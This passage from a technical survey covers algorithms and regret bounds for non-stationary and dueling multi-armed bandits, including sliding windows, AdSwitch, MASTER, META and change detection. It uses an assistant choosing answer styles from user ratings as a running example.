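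A less regular test used 100,000 rounds and mean rewards that moved in straight lines between random values, changing direction at 30 random times. Over 50 runs with two arms, SW-UCB with a known V did best. Bandit-over-bandit did best among the algorithms that didn't know V, earning about as much as EXP3.S, which did. Rewards could be negative in this test, and ordinary UCB ended with a total below zero. The ranking was similar in a linear bandit with five features and 40 options per round, although ordinary UCB did much better there.

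Cheung and colleagues also tested the algorithms on 50,000 loan applications to an American online car lender, covering 276 days. The learner set a price for each loan, and the customer accepted or declined. Bandit-over-bandit had at least 24% less regret than both the blind window and ordinary UCB, and at least 32% less than the lender's own prices. Bandit-over-bandit and SW-UCB with a known V had the lowest regret.

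Cheung and colleagues simulated the customers' responses in this test. They fitted a linear model of demand to the data, allowed its parameters to change from day to day, and let the algorithms set prices for customers who behaved as the model predicted. This helps algorithms that assume a linear model and puts the lender at a disadvantage. The fitted parameters moved by about 190 in total, far above T^(1/3) ≈ 37, the point where the blind window loses its guarantee. Some of that movement was probably estimation error, because there were only about 180 applications per day.

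### Why no fixed window is safe

Exp3 can at best match the best window on its list, so the value of learning a window depends on how good fixed windows are. Mendelson and Tadmor, in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, prove a limit that holds even if the rewards change at most once. For every window between K and T rounds, there is a problem on which SW-UCB has regret of at least

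(1/20) · min{T, (K ln T)^(1/3)T^(2/3)}

EXP3.S has regret of order √(KT ln(KT)) on every problem with at most one change. This grows roughly as √T, so the T^(2/3) rate is a weakness of SW-UCB.

Mendelson and Tadmor use "belief inertia" for the tendency of old observations to preserve an outdated ranking of the arms. The effect is easiest to see in ε-greedy, which plays a random arm with probability ε and otherwise the arm with the highest average. Suppose arm 1 always pays ½, and arm 2 pays 0 until halfway through the horizon T and 1 afterwards. The average of arm 2 exceeds ½ only after the learner has seen more ones than zeros from it. Random exploration produces ones no faster than it produced zeros, so this may take the whole second half. More exploration doesn't help because it also produces more zeros before the change. The regret is at least T/8 for every ε. Ordinary UCB can also have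 regret proportional to T after a single change.

A window limits this inertia but does not remove it. Mendelson and Tadmor construct two problems with noiseless rewards, one where short windows do poorly and one where long windows do. When the window is full, their version of SW-UCB adds a bonus of √(2 ln τ / n) to the average reward of an arm played n times within it.

SW-UCB keeps playing worse arms even when the rewards never change. Suppose one of three arms always gives a reward of Δ = 0.25, the other two always give 0, and the window is 1,000 rounds. If 850 plays in the window went to the best arm and 150 to the other two, then one of those two has at most 75 plays and an index of at least 0.43. The best arm's index is only 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.38, so SW-UCB will not play it. SW-UCB can play the best arm only when at least 15% of the plays in its window went to worse arms.

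The learner must keep meeting this requirement because the window keeps dropping old plays. Each play of a worse arm stays in the window for only τ rounds, so it counts toward the requirement at most τ times. Counting plays this way shows that worse arms receive at least 3/23, or about 13%, of the rounds after the window fills. Over a million rounds, that is about 130,000 plays and a loss of at least 32,400 in reward.

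A longer window can resolve smaller gaps, so the construction uses a smaller gap Δ when the window length τ is larger. The critical gap is of order √(K ln τ / τ), and the regret is of order T√(K ln τ / τ).

**A single change that hurts a long window.** All arms give a reward of 0 at first. Because their averages are equal, SW-UCB plays them equally often until each has c plays, where c is about 2.75 ln τ. Then one arm starts to give a reward of 1 and the others about 0.85. The indices are tied when this happens, so with three arms, the new best arm can be chosen so that SW-UCB plays a different arm next with probability at least 2/3.

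If the learner plays a worse arm, the reward of 0.85 raises that arm's average by more than its bonus shrinks, so its index moves ahead of the others. The best arm still has c zeros, so its index stays lower. SW-UCB keeps playing the worse arm, and each play widens that arm's lead, until the initial zeros begin to leave the window. The learner loses about 0.15 per round for nearly τ rounds, so the regret is of order τ.

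With three arms and a million rounds, the constructions guarantee the following regret:

| Window | Critical gap | Regret with the small gap | Regret with one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 32,400 | 93 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 11,700 | 1,050 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 3,800 | 10,100 |

The two losses are equal, at about 5,300 each, when the window is about 53,000 rounds. In general, T√(K ln T / τ) equals τ when τ is (K ln T)^(1/3)T^(2/3), and the regret is of the same order. No window can therefore achieve a better rate on both problems.

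### How this fits the earlier √T bound

The bound of Garivier and Moulines, of order √(T log T) for a single change, is compatible with this result because it holds for fixed gaps. Its main part is of order

KT ln τ / (Δτ)

The small-gap construction instead chooses Δ based on the window length τ. Substituting Δ = √(K ln τ / τ) into the expression gives T√(K ln τ / τ), which is exactly the regret in that construction.

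At the window that Garivier and Moulines recommend for one change, the worst-case regret is at least of order √K · T^(3/4)(ln T)^(1/4), which grows faster than the T^(2/3) that a longer window allows. Over a million rounds, the recommended window is 7,434 rounds and the critical gap for three arms is about 0.10. In the running example, the gap between the short answer and the worked example is that large, so the worst case does not require an unusually small gap.

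*Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020) had already derived a gap-free upper bound of order S^(1/3)T^(2/3) for sliding windows, ignoring factors of K. It suggested that sliding windows might be unable to beat this rate in some cases, but it had no matching lower bound. Mendelson and Tadmor prove a lower bound with the same exponent of T for a single change. Their theorem covers only sliding windows, so it does not establish the same limit for discounting. The correct dependence on K and on larger numbers of changes is still open.

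### The horizon at which the difference appears

The rates T^(2/3) and √T differ by a factor of T^(1/6), which grows slowly. For three arms and at most one change, the table gives two lower bounds on the regret of SW-UCB with any fixed window and an upper bound on the regret of EXP3.S. The first column of results uses the general theorem, with its factor of 1/20. The second uses the two constructions directly, which gives a stronger bound for three arms. The last uses the full EXP3.S bound, with the exploration rate tuned to one change.

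| Horizon | SW-UCB, at least (theorem) | SW-UCB, at least (constructions) | EXP3.S, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 70 | 190 | 2,200 |
| 10^6 | 1,730 | 5,300 | 25,900 |
| 10^12 | 22 million | 67 million | 35 million |

The stronger lower bound for SW-UCB exceeds the guarantee for EXP3.S only after about 20 billion rounds, or about 20 trillion with the factor of 1/20, so the bounds do not show that EXP3.S is better at 10,000 or a million rounds. EXP3.S could become better earlier, because it may do better than its guarantee and SW-UCB may do worse than its lower bound. But SW-UCB had lower regret than EXP3.S in the simulations of Garivier and Moulines over 10,000 rounds and in those of Cheung and colleagues over up to 240,000 rounds. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to give up sliding windows at horizons of this length.

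In the theorem, the problem is chosen after the learner has fixed its window, so the theorem alone does not rule out learning a suitable window from the data. But bandit-over-bandit never uses a window longer than H, and the small-gap argument applies within each block. If Δ is the critical gap for a window of H rounds, every shorter window on the list fails as well, so at least 7% of the rounds go to worse arms, whichever windows Exp3 chooses.

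With three arms and a million rounds, the critical gap is about 0.2 and the regret is at least 13,700, even though the rewards never change. This regret grows like K^(1/4)T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, so a better analysis of bandit-over-bandit could not remove the extra term. To avoid that term, a learner must keep its data for much longer than √(KT) rounds while the rewards stay the same.

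## Detecting changes and restarting when drift is unknown, 2019–2026

A learner can avoid choosing a memory length by keeping all its data until it detects a change, and then restarting. Its memory grows each round while the reward distributions stay the same. Restarting discards outdated data at once, whereas a sliding window drops them gradually. The method works only if the learner detects the changes that matter.

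A learner can easily detect a decline in the arm it is playing. If approval of the short answer falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the ratings of a learner that has settled on short answers fall too. An improvement in a rejected arm does not show up in those ratings, which is the difficulty behind Garivier and Moulines's lower bound. The learner therefore has to keep testing the arms it has rejected, which loses reward when nothing has changed.

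Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means*, work out how often a learner should test if it knows the number of changes S. Suppose it plays each rejected arm with probability p per round, and each of these arms has a gap of Δ. Over T rounds, testing K arms costs KpΔT. Detecting a change of about Δ takes 1/Δ² plays, which the learner collects in 1/(pΔ²) rounds. Losing Δ in each of these rounds, for each of S changes, costs S/(pΔ). The two costs are equal at

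p = √(S/(KT)) / Δ

and both are then √(KST), the minimax rate. The formula requires both S and the size of the change, and a learner usually knows neither.

### AdSwitch: tests of several sizes at random times

Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019), in *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm*, gave the first algorithm that achieves this rate for K arms, up to logarithmic factors, without being tuned to S. They had solved the two-armed case a year earlier. Their algorithm, AdSwitch, divides the horizon into episodes and starts each with no data and all arms in a "good" set.

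AdSwitch plays the good arms in turn. When an arm's average over some stretch of the episode is clearly below the best good arm's, AdSwitch moves it to the "bad" set and records its average and gap. It then plays the bad arm only in occasional tests. It starts a new episode if a good arm's averages over two stretches differ by more than chance would explain, or if a bad arm's recent average differs from its recorded average by more than a quarter of the recorded gap plus a margin for noise.

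The tests come in several sizes. A test for a change of size ε takes about 1/ε² plays, which AdSwitch collects almost consecutively so that the arm is unlikely to change halfway through. In every round, such a test starts with probability

ε √(ℓ/(KT))

where ℓ is the number of the current episode. Large improvements cost more per round while they go unnoticed, but they need far fewer plays to detect, so AdSwitch can afford to look for them more often. The random timing matters because a temporary improvement could otherwise fall between two scheduled tests.

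The table applies these formulas to the worked example, which has a mean of 0.6 and a gap of 0.1, in the first episode with three arms and a million rounds. It omits logarithmic factors.

| Size of change | Tests in a million rounds | Plays per test | Reward lost to testing | Average wait for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 | 100 | 577 | 17,300 rounds |
| 0.2 | 115 | 25 | 289 | 8,700 rounds |
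| 0.4 | 231 | 6 | 144 | 4,300 rounds |

The testing losses halve from row to row, so the total over all sizes is at most twice the loss for the smallest size. An arm that improves by ε gains a lead of less than ε over the others, so the loss while waiting is at most ε times the wait. This product is about 1,730, or √(KT), for every size, so AdSwitch doesn't need the size of an improvement as an input.

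Using ℓ in place of the unknown S works because, with high probability, AdSwitch never raises a false alarm. The episode number ℓ then never exceeds S + 1, so testing adds regret of at most order √(K(S+1)T). AdSwitch tests too rarely at first, but it tests more often after each restart, so the regret from waiting to detect a change falls to √(KT/ℓ) after the restart that begins episode ℓ. Since the sum of 1/√ℓ over S episodes is at most 2√S, the total regret from waiting is at most order √(KST).

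Chen, Lee, Luo and Wei extended the idea in the same year to contextual bandits, where the learner sees information about the user before choosing an arm. The learner competes with the best policy in a given set, where a policy is a rule that assigns arms to users. The two groups compare their results in *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information* (2019). *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* credits Chen and coauthors with also showing that AdSwitch achieves the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate without knowing the variation budget V. This settled, at least for rates, the question that Kocsis and Szepesvári had left open in 2006.

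In practice AdSwitch is slow to reject bad arms and slow to compute. With the constant from Besson's experimental implementation, *Source code for Policies.AdSwitchNew*, it needs nearly 2,500 plays to reject the analogy and about 22,000 to reject the worked example at a horizon of a million rounds. Each episode long enough to reject both therefore loses about 3,000 thumbs-up. The check for changes in good arms compares every pair of stretches, which takes time proportional to Kt³ at round t. Besson reduces the computation by checking only every 50 rounds and considering only every 20th starting point.

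### MASTER: copies of a learner at several time scales

AdSwitch tests arms one by one, which becomes impractical if there are thousands of arms or if actions affect later situations. MASTER, introduced by Wei and Luo (2021) in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, instead tests the learner as a whole. It adds a schedule of restarts to an existing algorithm for fixed rewards.

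The base algorithm must report an optimistic estimate of the best available mean reward in every round. For UCB, this is the highest index. When little changes, the estimate must be at least about as high as the best mean, and its average over t rounds may exceed the average reward by at most about ρ(t), which falls roughly like 1/√t. MASTER then works as follows:

1. Take a block of 2^n rounds and start a copy of the base algorithm that covers all of it. For every smaller power of two, 2^m, cut the block into pieces of 2^m rounds and give each piece its own fresh copy with probability ρ(2^n)/ρ(2^m), or about √(2^m/2^n).
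2. In each round, follow the copy with the shortest piece among those that cover the round. Only this copy learns from the reward, while the others pause.
3. When a copy finishes, compare its average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began. If the reward is higher by a set margin, some arm has improved, so restart.
4. In every round, compare the average reward since the block began with the average optimistic estimate. If the reward is lower by a set margin, the learner is doing worse than it should with fixed rewards, so restart.
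5. If the block ends without an alarm, begin a new one of twice the length.

A block of 1,024 rounds contains on average two copies of 256 rounds, four of 64 and eight of 16. Suppose approval of the analogy jumps to 0.9 late in the block, when the longest copy has almost stopped using analogies. A fresh copy tries every style again, finds the improvement and earns more than the old optimistic estimate, which triggers the test in step 3. A short copy can detect a large improvement, but detecting a small improvement takes a long copy because averages over few rounds are noisy. Short copies are more numerous, so the algorithm detects large improvements sooner, as AdSwitch does.

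Bandit-over-bandit also runs a base algorithm at several time scales, but it tries to learn which scale earns the most and pays T^(3/4) for doing so. MASTER uses its copies only to detect changes. Wei and Luo's regret bound is the smaller of

√(ST) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the problem, with neither S nor V as an input. When nothing changes, the bound is of order √T.

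Wei and Luo emphasise the √(ST) part for linear bandits and reinforcement learning. They note that, for these problems, earlier methods with a fixed window, discount factor or restart period had regret of order S^(1/3)T^(2/3) at best, even when S was known. With 100 changes in a million rounds, √(ST) is 10,000 and S^(1/3)T^(2/3) is about 46,000.

### Changes that a learner can ignore

The bounds for AdSwitch and MASTER still depend on S or V, and both measures include changes that do no harm. In the earlier example of users slowly tiring of analogies, the means change 9,999 times while the short answer stays best. Counting only changes of the best arm would solve that case, but some of those changes can also be too brief to matter.

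Suk and Kpotufe set a stricter criterion in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021). An arm has significant regret over an interval of n rounds if playing it in every round of the interval would lose at least √(Kn) compared with playing the best arm of each round. A significant shift occurs once every arm has had significant regret over some interval since the previous significant shift.

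The threshold √(Kn) is about the regret a good learner incurs when it learns a new problem from scratch over n rounds. While some arm's regret stays below this threshold on every interval, playing that arm throughout adds no more regret than restarting would. Once every arm has exceeded the threshold on some interval, no single arm is good enough for the whole period, and the learner has to explore again.

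Suppose the worked example overtakes the short answer by 0.1 for 200 rounds, and then the old order returns. A learner that ignores the reversal loses 20 thumbs-up, which is below the threshold of √(3 · 200), or about 24. If this happens every 100,000 rounds, the best arm changes 20 times in a million rounds, but there is no significant shift. A learner that always gives short answers loses about 200 thumbs-up in total. If the same reversal happened every 1,000 rounds, the losses would add up to significant regret after about 7,500 rounds.

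Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, drops an arm when its estimated regret over some interval becomes significant, and restarts only when it has dropped every arm. It brings all dropped arms back at random times, for stretches of different lengths, to check whether they have improved. Its regret is of order √(K(S̃+1)T), where S̃ is the number of significant shifts, and META needs no estimate of S̃. META also achieves the (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate. In the example with 20 changes of the best arm, replacing S with S̃ lowers the rate from about 7,900 to 1,700, ignoring constants and logarithms.

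META's regret is measured against the best arm in each round. Suk and Kpotufe left open whether an algorithm can adapt in the same way when regret is measured against an arbitrary sequence of arms, a setting EXP3.S handles when given the number of switches.

### Horizons at which MASTER can detect a change

Wei and Luo did not test MASTER in experiments. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, show that its tests cannot work at ordinary horizons. The reason is visible in the margins. For a copy of t rounds, the test for improvement requires the average reward to exceed the optimistic estimate by

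54 (log₂ T + 1) log(T/δ) ρ(t)

where δ is the permitted probability of error. The test for a decline has a margin one third as large. Rewards and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can never exceed 1. At a million rounds, even the most favourable values, δ close to 1 and ρ(t) = 1/√T, give margins of about 15.6 for an improvement and 5.2 for a decline.

Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that the horizon must be at least 1.24 billion rounds before both tests can fire. By the same formula, the test for a decline alone could fire with a horizon of about 80 million rounds. With the function ρ that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, the minimum horizon for both tests rises to 143 billion rounds for two arms. If the quantities in the tests differ by at most 0.1, the horizon must be at least 313 billion rounds, even with the most favourable ρ.

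Without alarms, MASTER becomes a random restarting scheme. In a run of a million rounds, the last block begins at round 524,288 and lasts to the end. The copy that covers the whole block is active only when no shorter copy covers the current round, which happens about 4% of the time if ρ(t) is proportional to 1/√t. In the other rounds, MASTER follows copies that started recently and will soon lose what they have learned. These copies adapt to changes, but they also relearn the arms repeatedly when nothing has changed.

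The regret bound has the same problem with constants. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that, written out in full, it is at least

24 (log₂ T + 1) log T · √T · (1 + 15 log T)

For a million rounds, the bound is about 1.4 billion lost thumbs-up. It falls below T only when T reaches about 4 × 10^14 rounds, which would take more than a thousand years for an assistant that receives a billion ratings a day.

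Gerogiannis and colleagues also simulated bandits with abrupt changes. MASTER behaved as their calculations had predicted, and methods with statistical change detectors consistently outperformed MASTER and other random restarting schemes. Smaller margins might make MASTER's tests useful, but the published proof would no longer apply.

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, reports an error in the analysis of MASTER's random schedule. A central lemma conditions on an event but still uses the unconditional scheduling probabilities. Gerogiannis and colleagues found no way to repair the argument and consider the regret bound invalid. The rate may still be correct, but MASTER's guarantee should count as unproven until someone finds another proof.

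The optimal rates for K arms do not depend on MASTER, because AdSwitch and META have their own proofs. For linear bandits with a fixed set of options, Hong, Li and Tewari (2022) reach the T^(2/3) rate another way in *An Optimization-based Algorithm for Non-stationary Kernel Bandits without Prior Knowledge*. Their algorithm, ADA-OPKB, chooses options at random and restarts when it detects a change in the reward function. It divides observed rewards by a measure of how likely the learner was to gain that information, which avoids the least-squares error described earlier. With d features, its regret is of order d^(2/3)V^(1/3)T^(2/3) without knowledge of V. This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, whereas the bound claimed for MASTER has a factor of d instead of d^(2/3).

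### Detectors that monitor rewards directly

MASTER checks for changes indirectly, through violations of a regret guarantee, and such guarantees are usually very loose. Methods from quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, test the observations directly and are designed to raise an alarm soon after a change while keeping false alarms rare.

*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) applies this idea in an algorithm called GLR-klUCB. For each arm, a detector splits the rewards since the last restart into an older and a newer part and tests whether two separate means fit them much better than one. Suppose the analogy earned 40 thumbs-up in its first 100 plays and 35 in the next 50. These data are about 460 times as likely with rates of 0.4 and 0.7 as with a single rate of 0.5. But the detector checks every possible split and repeats the test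 as new ratings arrive, so this evidence is weaker than it seems, and the threshold for an alarm has to be much higher.

GLR-klUCB also uses a small share of rounds to play every arm, so that the detectors have data on rejected arms. Gerogiannis and colleagues describe it as the leading method for abrupt changes and report that it significantly outperforms AdSwitch. The comparison in the 2019 paper used a simplified AdSwitch, and only at short horizons because it requires a lot of computation.

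*DAL* (2025) generalises the approach by adding a change detector to any bandit algorithm designed for fixed rewards. In its experiments, it outperforms earlier methods on simulated and real data.

DARLING does the same for reinforcement learning with abrupt changes. At regular intervals, it spends an episode choosing actions at random and uses the results only to detect changes. Separate detectors monitor the rewards and the transitions between states, and an alarm resets both the base algorithm and the detectors. The frequency of these episodes changes after each restart. The base algorithm therefore learns only from actions it selected itself.

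When there are finitely many situations and actions, DARLING's regret grows like √(ST) without knowledge of S, and Gerogiannis and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. In their experiments, DARLING outperformed all alternatives, even under gradual drift, which its theory does not cover. In the simplest of these experiments, MASTER's tests required a horizon of at least about 8 × 10^20 episodes, so MASTER was a weak competitor there.

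The algorithms that perform better have narrower guarantees. Zhang points out that the theorems for GLR-klUCB and DAL assume that changes are far enough apart or that the detectors receive enough data. DARLING also requires separated changes and a learner that can reach the situations in which they occur. AdSwitch needs no such condition, and its proof covers even changes that are too small or too close together to detect, because missing them adds little regret. Users currently have to choose between a guarantee for every sequence of abrupt changes and an algorithm that has performed well at realistic horizons.

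### Adaptive windows for changes that affect every arm

A learner doesn't need to re-test rejected arms if a change always shows up in the arm it is playing. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study global changes, in which the arms change together. In their factory example, each arm is the correlation between two sensors, and many correlations shift at once when the system moves into another state. For the assistant, a new group of users with different tastes could have a similar effect.

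They build on ADWIN, an older method for tracking the mean of a single stream of data. ADWIN keeps a window that grows by one observation per round. It compares the averages of the older and newer parts for every possible split, with n₁ and n₂ observations, and drops the older part if the averages differ by at least

√(log(1/δ) / (2n₁)) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n₂))

Suppose δ = 1/T³, the horizon T is a million rounds, and the mean falls from 0.7 to 0.4 after 10,000 observations. The difference reaches the threshold after about 320 new observations. A fall of only 0.1 takes about 7,000, but the outdated average does less damage in each round.

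Komiyama and colleagues prove that ADWIN's total estimation error over T rounds is of order √T if the mean never changes and √(ST) if it changes S times, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for changes of any size and spacing. If the mean drifts by at most b per round, the window tends to grow to order b^(−2/3), and the total error is of order b^(1/3)T, the same scaling as for the best fixed window when the drift is known. ADWIN can therefore find a suitable memory length from the data when the speed of change is unknown, provided the learner can observe a single stream in every round.

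In a bandit, the learner observes a reward only from the arm it plays. Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm, ADR-bandit, attaches a detector to each arm and restarts the base learner when any detector finds a change. ADWIN discards only the older part of the data, but ADR-bandit discards the newer part as well. Otherwise, because a rejected arm has few recent plays, rewards from before the change could dominate its average for a long time.

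ADR-bandit never forces the learner to explore, so with fixed rewards it keeps the logarithmic regret of its base learner as long as no detector raises a false alarm. When changes are global, its regret is of order √T for a fixed number of abrupt changes and b^(1/3)T for gradual drift, up to logarithmic factors. The proofs require the base learner to regularly play at least one arm, so that that arm's detector keeps receiving data. This property is hard to prove for Thompson sampling, so Komiyama and colleagues designed a variant of UCB for the analysis.

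This does not contradict Garivier and Moulines's lower bound, because their construction improves a single inferior arm and leaves the others unchanged, which the assumption of global changes excludes. If only the analogy improved, ADR-bandit could miss it for a very long time. Its guarantee is therefore useful only when there is good reason to expect the arms to change together.

### The price of not knowing whether anything will change

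Zhang calculates, up to constant factors, how much reward a learner must give up to guard against a hidden improvement when rewards have no noise. One arm always gives a reward of ½. The other K − 1 arms start at ½ − g, but one of them may rise to ½ + g at an unknown time. The learner knows all these values but not whether an arm will improve, which one, or when. A single play of the improved arm reveals the change.

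The learner can play the usual best arm and, with probability p per round, try one of the others at random. If nothing changes, this costs gpT. If an arm improves, the learner finds it after (K − 1)/p rounds on average and loses g in each round of waiting. With g = 0.25, three arms and a million rounds, the costs are:

| Chance of a test per round | Regret if nothing changes | Average wait | Regret after an improvement, at most |
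|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 354 | 1,400 rounds | 707 |
| 0.014% | 35 | 14,000 rounds | 3,600 |
| 0.0014% | 3.5 | 141,000 rounds | 35,400 |
| 0 | 0 | never found | 250,000 |

Testing more often than in the top row raises the regret bound in both cases. Below that frequency, cutting the cost of testing by a factor of ten makes a missed improvement up to ten times as expensive. Zhang proves that no other strategy can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. If r is the regret without a change, the worst regret after one improvement is of order

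g√((K−1)T) + g²(K−1)T / (r + g(K−1))

or gT if that is smaller. The result is the same if the improvement is only temporary.

This formula explains the factor of (T/K)^(1/4) from the previous section. In Zhang's noiseless problems, a learner that knows the budget can limit its regret to order K if nothing changes and to order √(KT) if V is ½. Suppose a learner that doesn't know the budget always stays within a factor C of these values. Its regret without a change is then at most about CK, and for a fixed g the formula implies a regret of at least order T/C after an improvement. By assumption, this regret is also at most about C√(KT), so C² must be at least of order √(T/K), and C at least of order (T/K)^(1/4).

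The result is consistent with the optimal rates of AdSwitch and META. Those rates allow regret of order √(KT) even when nothing changes, which noisy rewards make unavoidable in the worst case. This allowance is large enough to include the regret from the tests in the top row of the table. The extra regret appears on easy problems, where a learner that could rely on fixed rewards would incur much less.

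With three answer styles and fixed rewards, the logarithmic bound for ordinary UCB is about 1,470 at a million rounds, while √(KT) is about 1,730, ignoring constants. At this horizon, the rates alone are little reason to give up protection against hidden improvements, but at 10^12 rounds the figures are about 2,950 and 1.7 million.

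## Dueling bandits with a known amount of preference change, 2021–2022

If the learner knows how much preferences will change, the best possible regret rates for duels match those for numerical rewards, up to logarithmic factors, even though a duel gives only one bit of information about two arms. The learner can't distinguish two equally good arms from two equally bad ones by dueling them, since in both cases each arm may win half the time. The algorithms that first reached these rates use neither a sliding window nor discounting.

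### What a duel costs

Suppose the assistant now has five answer styles. One of them, the Condorcet winner, beats each of the others 70% of the time, and the others are evenly matched. The winner's lead over each other style, defined as its probability of winning minus ½, is 0.2. The regret of a duel is the average of the winner's leads over the two chosen arms, so it is 0.1 when the winner duels another style, 0.2 when two other styles duel, and zero only when both arms are the winner.

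Dueling the winner against itself incurs no regret but yields no information, even if users stop liking that arm. A learner with numerical rewards would detect such a decline in the arm it plays, but a dueling learner incurs regret in every duel that could reveal a change.

*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) also studies weak regret, which counts only the better of the two arms in a duel. Strong regret, the usual measure, averages over both. Weak regret suits cases where the user sees both options and can ignore the worse one. Once the learner has found the winning arm, it can pair that arm with any other without adding weak regret.

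Many changes in preferences do not matter for either measure. Five styles have ten pairwise probabilities, and only four of them involve the winner. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example with three arms, in which the first beats each of the others with probability 0.55 in every round. The second arm beats the third with probability 1 in odd rounds and probability 0 in even rounds. The preference matrix changes every round and the variation budget V is T − 1, but the winner never changes.

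### Two players choose the arms

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, turn the duel into two ordinary bandit problems. They build on "sparring", an idea that Ailon and colleagues had proposed without a regret guarantee. Two copies of an adversarial bandit algorithm, the row player and the column player, each choose one arm:

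1. The row player draws arm i and the column player draws arm j, each from its own probabilities.
2. The learner duels i against j.
3. The row player receives a reward of 1 if i wins and 0 otherwise. The column player receives the opposite.
4. Each player updates its weights as if it had played an ordinary bandit.

If the row player had chosen some other arm b, it would have won with probability P(b, j) instead of P(i, j). The column player would have won with probability P(b, i) instead of P(j, i). Since P(i, j) + P(j, i) = 1, the two differences add up to

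[P(b, j) − P(i, j)] + [P(b, i) − P(j, i)] = P(b, i) + P(b, j) − 1

If b is the current winner, the regret of the duel is half of the right-hand side. The learner's regret is therefore the average of the two players' regrets, so any algorithm that keeps both low also solves the dueling problem.

The players can't simply run UCB, because their rewards depend on each other's choices. An analogy wins often while the opponent picks weak styles and less often once the opponent improves, even if users' preferences never change. Garivier and Moulines's analysis of sliding-window and discounted UCB requires reward distributions to stay constant between changes. Exp3 and its relatives work with any sequence of rewards, including one that reacts to the learner's earlier choices. The split also lets each player learn about K arms instead of K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

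For a fixed comparison arm, Saha and Gupta's basic algorithm, DEX3.P, has static regret of order √(KT) up to logarithms. To follow changes, DEX3.S adds the mixing term from EXP3.S. With η for the exploration rate and x̂(a) for the estimated reward of arm a, each player changes the weight w(a) to

w(a) exp(η x̂(a)/(2K)) + (e/T) W

where W is the player's total weight. The estimate is the one from EXP3.S plus a small bonus that is larger for rarely chosen arms. The bonus makes the regret bound hold with high probability and not only on average.

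### The same rates as for rewards

Let S be the number of stretches between changes, which is one more than the number of changes. If S is known, setting η = 2√(SK/T) gives regret of order √(SKT) up to logarithms. If S is unknown, the learner can set η = 2√(K/T), but the bound rises to S√(KT). EXP3.S has the same two rates for numerical rewards.

If the learner knows V instead, it sets η = ½(KV/T)^(1/3), and the main part of the bound is (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3), the same rate as Rexp3 has for rewards. The proof divides the horizon into blocks, as the proof for Rexp3 does, but DEX3.S does not restart between them.

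Saha and Gupta prove lower bounds with the same rates for three or more arms. In each stretch of their construction, a randomly chosen arm, the hidden winner, beats all others with probability ½ + ε. Arm 1 beats all the rest with the same probability, and all other pairs are even. Arm 1 therefore looks best until the learner has dueled it often enough against the hidden winner. Because ε is small, this takes so many duels that no learner can do better than √(SKT) or (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to constants.

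The theorem for S is more flexible than its usual description suggests. It holds against any sequence of comparison arms with at most S stretches, so S can count only changes of the winner. In the example of Kleine Buening and Saha, S = 1. The theorem also doesn't require a Condorcet winner, because the learner can be compared with the arm most likely to beat the two it chose. The bound in terms of V lacks this flexibility because V includes every change in the matrix.

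Borda scores are harder to track, because they count results against all other arms equally, while the players mostly meet strong opponents. Saha and Gupta correct for this by dividing each outcome by both players' probabilities, which makes the estimates noisier. The regret bound becomes

T^(5/6) · (S/K²)^(1/6) + T^(2/3) · K^(1/3) · √S

up to logarithms. At a million rounds T^(5/6) is 100,000, ten times the T^(2/3) that is possible when preferences stay fixed.

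### From exploration rate to memory length

Suppose the assistant runs for 100,000 duels with K = 5, and the winner changes every 20,000 duels, four times in all. Each change replaces one 70% winner with another, so the new winner's chance of beating the old one rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and V is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. There are five stretches, so the rate √(SKT) is about 1,580. The rate is about 4,310 for a learner that knows only V and about 3,540 for a learner that knows neither S nor V. These figures ignore constants and logarithms.

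Those factors are large. For a 1% chance of failure, the logarithm in the theorem increases the regret bound from 1,580 to about 29,000, while a learner that picked both arms at random would have a regret of only 16,000. The theorem still shows how regret scales, but its bound is too large to be useful at this horizon.

DEX3.S has no explicit memory length. The nearest equivalent is the stretch length for which its exploration rate η is the recommended one, T/S or 4K/η². Here η is about 0.032, so each player picks a random arm in 3.2% of rounds, and the stretch is 20,000 duels. For numerical rewards, the SW-UCB formula for four changes gives a window of only about 1,070 rounds. Under a variation budget, the proof uses blocks of order K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3), or about 2,700 duels. This is the same scaling as for restarts with numerical rewards.

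DEX3.S reacts faster than the figure of 20,000 implies. In a rough calculation without noise, the mixing term and the bonus keep the weight of each losing style at about 7% of the winner's, so a style that becomes the new winner needs about 3,500 duels to match the old winner's weight. A window drops all outdated data after τ rounds, but under DEX3.S the old winner's advantage shrinks only as fast as new evidence accumulates.

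Saha and Gupta's simulations do little to show the value of the mixing term. With K = S = 10, DEX3.S did only slightly better at long horizons than DEX3.P and REX3, an older dueling algorithm with only a static regret guarantee. With V = 10, its regret was close to REX3's. The first test was easy for algorithms that don't forget. The probabilities started at random values between 0 and 1, and each change moved them by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05. Nine such changes shift a probability by only about 0.15 in total, so an arm favoured early on could often remain a good choice.

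### Resetting after a lost series

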